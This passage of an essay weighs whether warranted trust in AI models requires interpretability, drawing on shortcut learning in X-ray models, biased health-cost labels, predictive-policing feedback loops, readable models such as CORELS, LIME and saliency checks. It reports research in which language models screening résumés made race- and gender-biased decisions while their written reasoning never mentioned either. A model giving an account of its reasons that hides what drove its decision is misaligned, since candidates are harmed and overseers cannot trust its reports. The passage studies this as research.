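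Zech and colleagues describe another shortcut. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs also show a tube, which is easier to see than the collapse. A network that looks for tubes could be accurate in tests at many other hospitals. But in an emergency department it would miss the patients who most need a diagnosis, because they haven't been treated yet and so have no tube. A researcher could discover this by comparing the network's results for patients with and without tubes, but only after realising that tubes might matter.

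Some later research looks for shortcuts in the data before anyone relies on a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one kind of shortcut. If a detector can tell a dataset's positive X-rays from its negative ones by sharpness alone, a diagnostic model could do so too. The detectors found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three others curated by medical professionals. This is encouraging, although a detector can find only the shortcut it was built for. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* calls shortcut learning a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found many COVID-19 models but a lack of clinically viable ones.

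### Records of unequal treatment

A model can predict its labels accurately, for reasons that look sensible, and still do harm if the labels don't measure what its users want to know. Many American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients with complex health needs for programmes that give them extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used one. Its developers had left race out of the inputs and trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year.

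The algorithm's cost forecasts were fair to both groups the researchers compared. At the median risk score, Black patients' care went on to cost $5,147 and White patients' care $4,995. But among patients whose scores were just high enough for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. With the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year, partly because of barriers to access. In these circumstances, Obermeyer and colleagues write, "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health". Black patients made up 17.7% of those the algorithm selected automatically, but would have made up 46.5% if it had ranked equally sick patients equally.

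The researchers then trained three models of their own, each on a different label and again without race as an input. The choice of label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group, from 14.1% when the model predicted total cost to 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The share was 21.0% when the model predicted avoidable costs, such as emergency visits.

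The researchers found the fault by comparing scores with patients' actual health. Reading the algorithm might not have helped much, since a doctor who learned that high past spending raised a patient's score would probably have thought it reasonable. The researchers did need to know what the algorithm predicted, but a developer can state that in a sentence without explaining how the model works. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the finding on more than 3.5 million patients across the country. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined cost and health, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

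In predictive policing, a biased record can also grow, because the police find crime only where they go. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed a simple model of this. One officer covers two areas and each day picks one at random, in proportion to the crimes recorded there so far. If the officer finds a crime, it goes into the record. Suppose that a visit to area A uncovers a crime 10% of the time and a visit to area B 11% of the time, and that the areas start with equal records. Ideally, the officer would spend about 48% of the time in A (10/21). But if A has a share x of the recorded crimes, the chance that the next recorded crime comes from A is:

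10x / (10x + 11(1 − x))

At x = 50%, this is 48%, so A's share of the record tends to fall. The officer then goes to A less often, so the next recorded crime is even less likely to come from there. The formula gives less than x for every share between 0 and 100%, so A's share keeps falling, and in the long run the officer goes only to B. If both areas had exactly the same amount of crime, the split would settle at a level that depended on the starting record and chance, and the system would never learn that they were equal. Crimes that residents report themselves reduce the effect but don't remove it.

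This feedback can occur even when the formula is easy to understand. PredPol, a commercial system, gave each area a background rate of crime and, after each recorded crime, added a boost that faded over time. The formula included nothing about who lived there. Ensign and colleagues describe an earlier simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, who compared PredPol's predictions for drug crime in Oakland with an estimate of drug use based on public health data. The system would have repeatedly sent police to the same neighbourhoods, which were predominantly Black according to the *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019). The chapter describes a similar loop in hiring tools that Amazon and others trained on past data. Lum and Isaac found the problem in PredPol by comparing its predictions with an independent source. Ensign and colleagues' remedy also treats the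 prediction system as a black box, changing only its inputs.

More recent hiring systems use large language models to read résumés. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested several models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, by changing the names on real résumés to suggest a different race or gender. In a simple test, instructions not to discriminate almost eliminated the bias. Adding realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture from its careers page or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, brought it back. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates.

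Telling the models to write out their reasoning did not expose the bias. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet's decisions on 63 résumés changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, yet its reasoning never mentioned either. Removing the names would not have eliminated the bias, because the models also favoured candidates with links to historically Black colleges. The source of the preference is unclear. It runs against the discrimination one would expect in old hiring records, and it persisted when the researchers deleted every phrase about diversity from the company description.

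The researchers found this bias by comparing outputs, but used the models' internals to reduce it. They did this in the open models, whose internal numbers they could read and change. They averaged the activity for inputs that suggested one race or gender, did the same for the other, and used the difference between the averages as a direction. While the model read a résumé, they moved its activity along that direction to a neutral midpoint. This brought the gaps below 2.5% in every test. It also worked on the college links, even though they hadn't used any to find the direction, which is good evidence that the models were inferring race from the college. The fix lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points.

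### When a wrong reason matters

Caruana points out that the pneumonia model, including its asthma pattern, is a good one for a health insurer, which wants to know how patients will fare with the care they usually get. Asthmatic patients do survive more often with that care. But a hospital deciding whom to admit needs to know how patients would fare without it, and for that purpose the same pattern is dangerous. In a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana adds that models score better on a test set when they learn such patterns. The model's parameters would be the same for both uses, so someone who understood every one of them would still have to ask what the model was for.

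Even the insurer's use is safe only while hospitals keep treating asthmatic patients urgently, because acting on a model's predictions can make the pattern behind them stop holding. If hospitals began to follow the model and send these patients home, more of them would die, and the insurer's forecasts would be wrong as well.

Philosophers often discuss the example of someone who glances at a stopped clock at ten past four, when it happens to show the right time. The person forms a true belief, but by luck, because the hands would have pointed to the same place at any hour. Like the clock, a model that relies on a shortcut gives right answers that don't depend on what makes them right. The model's flaw is harder to catch, though. A second look at the clock an hour later would expose it, whereas the model that relies on the stamped letter would be right on about 950 of every 1,000 scans for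 as long as it stayed at the first hospital. The shortcut works until the link between the letter and the right answer changes, and testing the model on more scans from the same hospital gives no hint of when that will happen.

This is good enough for some purposes. A detector that relies on white backgrounds may work for a photo library that only wants to sort its own stock pictures, and the library can check a sample whenever it adds new ones. The chest tubes are different. A tube means that a doctor has already found the collapsed lung, so a model that relies on tubes doesn't help a hospital find the ones doctors have missed, even if its accuracy never falls.

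In hiring, a reason can be wrong regardless of how it affects accuracy. Karvonen and Marks had no record of which candidates would have done the job well, but they didn't need one, because two résumés that differed only in the name should have received the same answer. If an employer's model rejects someone because of their race, the employer can't defend the rejection by showing that the people the model accepted did their jobs well.

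## The argument that warranted trust requires interpretability

People who think that nobody can have warranted trust in a black box seldom spell out their reasoning, but it seems to need four premises:

1. Trust in a model is warranted only if people have good grounds to expect the model to do its task in the setting where they use it.
2. Held-out accuracy alone does not provide those grounds.
3. Only knowledge of how the model reaches its outputs can fill the gap.
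4. Interpretability methods supply that knowledge.

If the first three premises are true, warranted trust requires understanding the model. The fourth adds that people can get this understanding. Someone who accepted the first three but doubted that interpretability methods provide it would have to conclude that nobody should trust any black box at present, which is far more drastic than asking for more interpretability research.

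The first premise more or less follows from the meaning of "warranted". The failures of D'Amour and colleagues' image classifiers and of Epic's sepsis model are strong evidence that held-out accuracy is not enough to warrant trust. But researchers exposed most of these failures by running more tests or by comparing a model's outputs with better records, so the same cases count against the idea that only knowledge of a model's workings can provide the further evidence that trust requires. Baron and Robertson reject that idea, and Fan defends something close to it.

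A more modest claim is easier to defend. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in a medical model is a problem insofar as it might stop people from making sure that the model works on new patients, or from combining its output well with a clinician's judgement. On this view, opacity matters less when people can do both in another way.

### Medicines with unknown mechanisms

Doctors have recommended paracetamol for decades, yet researchers still don't fully understand how it relieves pain. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, use it as an example of trust without understanding. The philosopher Alex John London used a similar comparison in 2019 to defend black boxes in medicine. According to Buijsman, London argued that medicine has often lacked a theory of why its treatments work, so there is no reason to hold AI to a higher standard. Where doctors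 don't know the underlying causes of a disease, choosing an explainable model over a more accurate one leads to missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests.

A convincing explanation can do harm. For much of the twentieth century, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the chest muscles beneath it, on the theory that cutting away more tissue would stop the disease from returning. The theory was easy to understand, but clinical trials eventually showed that women who had smaller operations lived just as long. About nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials never reach the market, although most had a plausible theory behind them. A doctor choosing between a treatment with a good theory and one with good trial results should normally choose the one with good results.

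London concluded that a general preference for simpler models is a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* replies that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes, and that this preference gives designers a reason to build them. Doing so could benefit patients. Suppose doctors working alone are right 80% of the time and a black box is right 95% of the time. If the doctors follow the black box in a random half of cases, they will be right 87.5% of the time. They would do better if they always followed an interpretable model that is right 90% of the time. This is a good reason to build interpretable models for doctors who distrust black boxes, but it doesn't show that their distrust is justified.

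A more direct reply to London is that people trust paracetamol because researchers have tested it thoroughly, and most models never face such tests. A randomised trial assigns patients to a drug by chance and records what happens to them, so it measures the benefit that patients care about. The hospitals that first bought Epic's sepsis model had the company's own figures, which relied on billing codes. Babic and colleagues add that trust in a drug depends on the institutions behind it. Few people would trust the US Food and Drug Administration's approval of a drug if they thought the agency had no interest in patients' safety. Some AI companies now allow in outside assessors, but most models have no comparable institutions behind them.

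This reply shows that many black boxes don't yet deserve the trust that paracetamol does, but not that they have to be interpretable, because developers could put them through trials instead. Buijsman describes a Swedish study of breast cancer screening in which one radiologist and an AI system read the scans independently, in place of the usual two radiologists. Patients went for further tests if either flagged the scan. This saved a good deal of work and detected more cancers.

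Trial results probably go out of date faster for models than for drugs. Every packet of paracetamol contains the same molecule, and human bodies change slowly, but a developer can soon retrain a model, and a hospital can change the model's inputs by buying a new scanner. Doctors also partly understand how drugs work. They don't fully know how paracetamol relieves pain, but they know how an overdose damages the liver and have an antidote that interrupts the process. Patients could take the drug safely without anyone understanding the pain relief, but understanding the damage helped doctors treat overdoses. Similarly, an engineer might have little need to know how a network recognises a tumour, but still have a strong reason to find out what makes it miss one.

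### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply computational reliabilism, the theory that Ferrario and Loi draw on, to medicine. On this theory, if a system that calculates chemotherapy doses is reliable, a doctor is justified in believing that its doses are right. In a passage that Buijsman quotes, they write that the theory "makes no attempts to solve" opacity.

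*Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) lists three kinds of reliability indicator: the system's technical robustness, its fit with accepted scientific uses of computers, and the social process through which scientists come to accept its results. For the dose calculator, these might include trials at several hospitals, a development team that followed accepted methods, and years of scrutiny by cancer specialists.

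Durán and Jongsma also argue that transparency can't do what its supporters want. Suppose a black box sorts photographs of moles into types of skin cancer, and a second program reports that the black box uses each mole's size, shape and colour. Durán and Jongsma ask why anyone should believe the report, since the second program may be just as opaque as the black box and may have left out something important. A third program could check the second, but then someone would have to check the third. Durán and Pozzi call this the transparency regress. Researchers could end it by adding programs until one was simple enough for people to check, but Durán and Pozzi think that so many layers would make the exercise useless. Researchers could instead accept one of the explaining programs without checking it, but then they wouldn't have the justification they were looking for.

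The regress is a good objection to believing an explanation because it looks sensible. It is weaker against an explanation method whose error rate researchers have measured on models with planted shortcuts. They can do this without understanding how the method works, just as a laboratory can check a thermometer in boiling water. But someone who defends explanation methods in this way is relying on a track record, the kind of evidence that reliabilists recommend, so they can't also insist that a track record never justifies trust. The regress has no force against a model simple enough for people to read directly.

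Reliabilists also face a difficulty, because a system can be reliable in one setting and much less so in another, as Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network was. Philosophers call the general version of this the generality problem. People can describe the process behind any result in many ways, and its reliability depends on the description. Suppose a network reads 10,000 X-rays and is right about 98% of the 9,000 from fixed machines and 60% of the 1,000 from portable ones, or about 94% overall. A doctor looking at a portable X-ray should go by the 60%, but the hospital can calculate that figure only if someone thinks to separate the two kinds of machine. Engineers who knew what the network responded to would have a better idea of which groups to separate. This is probably the best argument for understanding models, but it shows that understanding helps people test a model, not that testing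 is impossible without it.

Reliabilists may also need to know something about what a system relies on before they can call it reliable. Durán and Pozzi discuss a neural network that identifies criminals from photographs of faces, with a reported accuracy of about 95%. They say it could count as reliable but people can't trust its outputs, because a judge who sentenced someone for the curve of their nose would violate due process. Buijsman thinks computational reliabilism would not count the network as reliable, since experts know that the shape of a face is no guide to criminality. On Buijsman's reading, people have to judge whether a system uses suitable evidence. That is easy when the input is only a face, but harder when it is a chest X-ray. The X-ray is suitable evidence for pneumonia, but a network might be using the metal marker in its corner, and radiologists can't object to that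 until someone discovers it, for example by covering the marker.

Reliabilism is least helpful where nobody can check the answers. Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, contrasts a program that classifies moles with one that picks the best candidate for a job. A biopsy can show whether a mole is cancerous, so the first program can build up a track record. The employer can never be sure that the hiring program chose correctly, because even if the new employee does well, a rejected candidate might have done better. People therefore have to argue about which qualities should count. It seems to follow that they need to know which qualities the program used, but Robbins doubts that current explanation methods can tell them. Believing such an explanation is like accepting a translation from a language that nobody else can read. Robbins therefore gives some support to the claim that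 a track record can't always make up for a lack of interpretability, but denies that explanations produced afterwards will.

Peters, in *Living with Uncertainty*, takes a middle position in a further reply to Koskinen. Human minds are opaque too, so a rule against trusting anything opaque would mean that nobody could trust a scientist. A neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease can point to signs on the brain scan, describe their training and cite their past accuracy, but can't fully explain what caused the judgement. Peters thinks developers can offer similar support for an opaque system. Beyond a good record, Peters also expects them to monitor the system and provide explanations that are "sufficiently faithful" to its workings. The comparison with people is limited because doctors tend to make mistakes that other doctors recognise, while a system may make mistakes that few hospitals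 would think to check for, such as diagnosing COVID-19 from the position of the collarbones.

Durán and Jongsma don't think reliability settles what a doctor should do. Suppose the dose calculator correctly identifies the dose that gives a patient the longest life. The patient might prefer a lower dose that causes less sickness. Reliable results are therefore necessary but not sufficient to justify treatment. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) found some of the original arguments compelling but saw "reasons for fear", the first being that someone can be justified in believing something without being justified in acting on it. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma acknowledge that several critics raised similar worries.

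### What interpretability is supposed to achieve

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan asks what people want interpretability for. According to Buijsman, Krishnan considers three purposes and argues that people can achieve all of them in other ways. One purpose is to justify believing an output, and Krishnan gives the reliabilist's answer that a sufficiently reliable process is enough for this.

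Another purpose of interpretability is to prevent discrimination. Krishnan replies that people can detect bias from the pattern of a system's outcomes and correct it with techniques that work on black boxes. Work by Obermeyer and colleagues on health care and by Karvonen and Marks on hiring mostly supports this. But Karvonen and Marks used the models' internals to reduce the bias, so correcting bias may sometimes require more access to a model than detecting it.

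The remaining purpose is to combine a system's output with a person's own judgement. Krishnan suggests that the person needs to know only which features the system used. For example, suppose a model gives a patient a 20% risk of a heart attack, and the patient then mentions chest pain, which triples the odds. If the model didn't include the pain, the doctor should raise the odds from 1:4 to 3:4, a risk of about 43%. If the model did include it, the risk is still 20%, and raising it would count the same symptom twice. A list of the model's inputs is enough for the doctor to tell which case applies. Buijsman doubts that this solves the problem in general, because showing people which features mattered to a model has mostly failed to improve their decisions in experiments.

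American courts have had the same difficulty with COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) says that the tool ignores the seriousness of the current crime, which judges are supposed to take into account themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. The company could have told them without revealing anything else about how COMPAS works.

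### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin, a computer scientist, thinks that people should be able to understand the models behind high-stakes decisions, but that explaining a black box is the wrong way to achieve this. An explanation that matched the black box perfectly would be a readable model that did the same job, so nobody would need the black box. Any other explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are. Rudin recommends building a readable model instead.

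One of Rudin's examples is a list of rules that a learning algorithm called CORELS produced from court data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if any of the following is true, and otherwise that they won't be:

- the person is male and aged 18 to 20
- the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences
- the person has more than three prior offences

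COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information, but on the Broward County data its rates of correct predictions and false alarms were similar to those of the three rules. CORELS looks for the list that makes this quantity as small as possible:

(share of training cases the list gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

The number λ sets how heavily the algorithm penalizes complexity. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm will add a rule only if the rule corrects at least 1% of the cases. Finding the best list is computationally hard because the number of possible lists is enormous, but CORELS found it for the Florida data in less than a minute.

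A short list of inputs also makes clerical errors less likely. Rudin supposes that staff enter each of COMPAS's 130 items wrongly 1% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in a person's file is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, about 73%. If staff enter only age, sex and prior offences, the chance is about 3%.

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms on a fixed set of data varied by at most 1%. The team gained much more by reading the results and correcting the problems they found in the data, and its most accurate models were simple. Rudin's claim is strongest for data of this sort, in which each input already means something, such as a person's age or a cable's inspection record. Rudin also thinks that some kinds of interpretability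 are possible for images without losing accuracy. Nobody has produced a short list of rules that can do what a large language model does, and Babic and colleagues, who support readable models where developers can build them, doubt that they can replace large systems trained on text and images.

Rudin proposes a law that would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require companies to report how accurate readable models are at the same task. Both proposals are sensible, because mistakes are easier to find and challenge in a readable model than in an equally accurate black box. People can support them without accepting that trust requires interpretability. Rudin's law would still permit a black box where no readable model did as well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey that Rudin co-wrote, criticizes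 reviews of the field for not distinguishing between designing a readable model and explaining a black box. The distinction matters for the argument about trust, because evidence that explanations are unreliable isn't evidence against readable models.

A readable model can still be objectionable. The first CORELS rule predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20 in the data, including any with no prior offences. The rule is easy to understand and therefore easy to challenge, but understanding it is no reason to trust it.

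### Reasons that explain and reasons that justify

Babic and colleagues use an invented case to show that understanding isn't sufficient for trust. A simple, transparent program allocates donated organs using factors that everyone accepts, and weighs them properly. Its one flaw is that it reduces the chance of a fair allocation by a tenth for patients who drive a red sports car. People who discovered this would trust the program less, even though they understood it perfectly.

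The case is consistent with the prerequisite claim and even shows a benefit of transparency. If 1 patient in 200 drives a red sports car, the rule will change roughly 1 allocation in 2,000, so a test of the program's overall fairness would almost certainly miss it. Someone who read the program would find it immediately. Someone with only a black box and a list of its named inputs could also find it, by wondering why the patient's car was an input and trying different values. This kind of check would be much harder on a program that took patients' whole medical and financial files as input.

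Babic and colleagues then distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the action whether or not they moved the person. In their example, a man who fears he has caught an infection gives blood because he knows the blood service will test it. Getting the test is his motivating reason, and it explains what he did. But his action was not justified, because he could have gone to his doctor for a test without putting other patients at risk.

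Babic and colleagues argue that people affected by an automated decision need normative reasons. In American federal courts, an appeal judge examines whether the trial judge's stated reasons were sound, and doesn't usually try to find out what actually motivated the decision. A patient low on the waiting list for a kidney should likewise hear how need, likely benefit and fairness support that position. Babic and colleagues want people to work out these justifications, because they don't think a machine can be left to decide which moral principles matter. They conclude that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if nobody can explain it.

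Much of this is convincing about past decisions. A panel of doctors can judge whether a patient deserved a higher place by comparing the patient's condition with everyone else's, without knowing how the program works. The panel could find the decision right even if the program reached it for a bad reason.

Trust also concerns future decisions, and for these the motivating reasons matter more, as they do with von Eschenbach's broker. An appeal court can uphold a sound opinion by a trial judge who is biased towards the police, but anyone deciding which judge should hear the next case would want to know about the bias. A program has no motives in the ordinary sense, but whatever its output depends on will likewise help determine its later decisions. A series of justifiable decisions is therefore weak evidence of how a program will handle a new kind of case, unless there is a separate reason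 to expect it to stay reliable.

It can also be hard to tell whether a decision was justified without knowing what produced it. Babic and colleagues imagine a kidney queue with 50 White patients, all in their fifties and in poor health, followed by 50 Black patients, all in their twenties and in good health. They find this order hard to justify, but consider whether a random draw could justify it. The probability of drawing that order at random is about 1 in 10²⁹, so nobody should believe a random draw was the cause. A rule that put the sickest patients first would always produce this order, and so would a rule that put White patients first. Many people would defend the first rule but almost nobody would defend the second, so the hospital has to find out which one the program followed. It could test this by changing the race in some patients' records while keeping their health the same, which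 again doesn't require seeing the program's internals.

Officials might also invent a justification afterwards. If a program ranks two patients for a kidney, and one needs it more urgently while the other would live longer with it, the hospital could defend either order. It could cite whichever consideration fitted the result, even if the program had ranked them by the colour of their cars. Babic and colleagues accept that people can produce false justifications, but point out that a stated reason at least gives others something to challenge. Comparing many decisions would help, because a hospital that cites urgency for one patient ought to apply it to the next.

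The claim that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model without an explanation is therefore correct if "reliable" means that the model reliably makes justifiable decisions in the conditions where people will use it. Reliabilists and their critics disagree about whether anyone can establish this for a black box.

### A right to be told why

People may be owed an explanation even if they have no reason to doubt the model. Some philosophers think that a procedure is just if it leads to the right result often enough. A criminal trial, for example, is meant to convict the guilty and free the innocent. On this view, a more accurate model makes a procedure more just. Buijsman sets out the opposing view that a defendant should have the chance to speak even if the court would reach the right verdict without hearing them. Similarly, an accurate model could wrong people by giving them no way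 to respond to its output.

Buijsman collects several arguments of this kind. Kate Vredenburgh holds that people have a right to informed self-advocacy, which includes knowing enough about a system's rules to pursue goals such as getting a mortgage and to challenge mistakes afterwards. Seth Lazar argues that those who use AI systems to exercise power over people need explanations to make that power legitimate, however good the results.

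Buijsman adds that explanations may improve results over time. A borrower might accept every fact in their file and still think the lender drew the wrong conclusion from them. They can't argue with the lender's reasoning unless they know what it was. A lender could publish its system's purpose, error rates and data sources without explaining how the model works, and this would help people object to the system as a whole. It wouldn't help a borrower who thinks the system is generally fair but made a mistake in their case.

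Since current methods can't properly explain many AI systems, a strict requirement to explain them would rule them out of high-risk decisions. Buijsman thinks that would go too far, because organisations have to explain the decision rather than the system. In one arrangement, an insurance company's AI system approves the claims it scores highly and sends the others to an employee, who judges them without its help. Everyone whose claim fails can therefore get reasons from the person who rejected it. Another system suggests which tests a doctor should run on a patient who may have sepsis, and the doctor makes a diagnosis from the results. In the insurance arrangement, customers whose claims go to an employee may wait longer for the money, and nobody can say why the system didn't approve them, but that is a smaller complaint than an unexplained rejection.

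*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments in medicine, similarly finds a compelling case against letting black boxes act on their own, but not against every medical AI system that lacks explainability. Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, also treats making algorithms understandable as a prima facie duty, one that holds unless something more important overrides it. A much more accurate diagnosis or an emergency that leaves no time for explanations might override it. Cheon thinks the duty serves the people whom decisions affect by making warranted trust possible, and the people who make the decisions by protecting their autonomy. A judge who follows a risk score without understanding it has partly given up the job of judging, even if the score is right.

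EU law already gives people some rights to an explanation. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects, and entitles people subject to such decisions to meaningful information about the logic involved. Rudin complained in 2018 that nobody knew whether an explanation under the regulation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. The EU's Court of Justice clarified much of this in February 2025, in a case about a mobile phone company that refused an Austrian customer a contract of about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to their data.

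The court also said that a complex mathematical formula would not be enough, but that telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. A company can find that out by running a black box with altered inputs, so the law doesn't require the company to understand the model's internal workings. Rudin doubts that such statements are adequate for high-stakes decisions, partly because the smallest change that would reverse a decision differs from one person to another. A borrower who is told that they would have been approved with $1,000 less debt still doesn't know how the lender weighed everything else.

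The EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses certain high-risk AI systems as the basis for a decision that seriously affects them. The organisation must clearly and meaningfully explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act's main duties for these systems do not apply yet. Like Buijsman's proposal, this right concerns the decision more than the mechanism, and an organisation could often satisfy it while using a black box. Neither law makes the right depend on whether the system is trustworthy, so the Austrian customer would have been entitled to the same explanation even if the credit agency had never made a mistake.

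## Whether explanations show what a model relies on

In the Austrian phone customer's case, the EU's Court of Justice called for an account of what the credit agency had actually done with the customer's data. An explanation can sound reasonable without meeting that standard. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) describes Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between plausible explanations, which seem reasonable to a human reader, and faithful ones, which correctly reflect how the model reached its output. Anyone can judge plausibility by reading the explanation, but judging faithfulness requires evidence about the model.

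Researchers often test explanations by hiding parts of the input. Suppose a model rejects a loan application, and the explanation is that it relied on three phrases in the application. If the model gives the same answer from those phrases alone, they are sufficient for the answer. If it also gives the same answer after researchers delete them, the explanation is incomplete.

### How LIME works

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, explains a single output of any model that people can run. It relies on the idea that a complicated model may behave quite simply for inputs close to the one in question. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe a procedure with four steps:

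1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in a photograph.
2. Make thousands of altered copies, each with a random selection of the parts removed. LIME deletes words and turns patches grey.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its outputs.
4. Fit a simple model to those outputs, usually a weighted sum of a few parts, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily.

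The weights in the simple model are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that makes this quantity as small as possible:

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

f(z) is the black box's output for an altered copy z, and g(z) is the simple model's prediction of that output. The weight π(z) is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original and σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance. A copy at distance σ counts about 37% as much as the original, and one at twice that distance about 2%. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, which Ribeiro and colleagues used to rule out any explanation with more than a fixed number of parts.

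Suppose a shoe detector gives a photograph a score of 0.90, and LIME divides the picture into the sole, the laces and the background. The score is 0.80 without the sole, 0.85 without the laces and 0.30 without the background, and removing several parts lowers the score by the sum of their separate losses. LIME will then give the sole a weight of 0.10, the laces 0.05 and the background 0.60, and the engineers will know that they have a problem, because the detector relies more on the background than on the shoe.

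Effects often don't add up this simply. Imagine a detector that gives a score of 1 if the sole or the laces are visible, and 0 if neither is. Covering either part alone leaves the score at 1, which would suggest that the detector uses neither. If LIME counts all four combinations of visible and covered parts equally, it gives each part a weight of 0.5. That is more informative, but it wrongly implies that covering the laces alone would lower the score by 0.5.

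Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this limit. If a weighted sum approximates a model poorly even for inputs close to the original, LIME may be unable to give a faithful explanation. The choice of parts can also rule out the right explanation. No set of patches can explain why a model labels sepia photographs "retro", because the whole image is sepia. They suggest measuring how well the simple model fits the altered copies and showing the user the result. In the example of the sole and the laces, the simple model would account for two-thirds of the variation in the scores.

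"Why Should I Trust You?" tested LIME on readable models trained to classify book and DVD reviews. The models used at most ten words per review, and the words they relied on could be read directly. LIME found more than 90% of those words. It also exposed a fault in a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christian and atheist ones with 94% held-out accuracy. LIME's explanations highlighted words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. Of the training messages that contained "Posting", 99% were in the atheist group. On a new collection of web pages about the two subjects, the classifier was right only 57% of the time.

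### Wolves, huskies and snow

In their best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if the picture had snow or a light area at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers but no explanations. Eight answers were right, but the classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The researchers asked the students whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. The students then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations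 and answered the same questions. Three independent evaluators judged whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations evidently helped the students see what the classifier was using. No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, but a second look alone seems unlikely to have led 13 more students to mention snow. The fall in trust is harder to interpret, because every student saw a bad classifier and the explanations might have lowered trust in a good one too.

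The flaw was also easy to find. Snow is easy to see, everyone knows that it isn't part of a wolf, and both mistakes were evidence that the classifier relied on it. Nearly half the students had thought of snow unaided. An engineer checking a medical model may have none of these advantages.

### Saliency maps and random networks

LIME treats a model as a black box, but most saliency methods calculate their maps from a network's parameters. The simplest uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Other methods modify this calculation, often to produce a cleaner picture.

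Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that if a map shows what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. They replaced the parameters of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. In a separate test, they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images. They compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

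The maps from plain gradients and a method called GradCAM changed when the model's parameters were randomised, so both methods passed. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed, even when all the parameters were random. Integrated Gradients was harder to judge, because people could still make out the shape of a bird in its maps after several layers were randomised, but the pattern of pixels that counted for and against the answer was unrelated to the original.

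An edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained model, produced pictures very similar to the maps that failed. Judging maps by eye can therefore mislead. A radiologist who sees a crisp outline around a tumour may conclude that the network found it, even though a network that had learned nothing would have produced much the same map.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the results depend on the images. If a picture contains only one object, a map may highlight it because there is little else to highlight. The experiments therefore used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, with one network trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. Each map highlighted the object its network was trained to name, so Guided Backpropagation passed the test, as did plain gradients.

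The original tests therefore don't show that Guided Backpropagation is useless for every task. Passing them doesn't show that a method is faithful either, since a map could change whenever the parameters change and still highlight the wrong pixels.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

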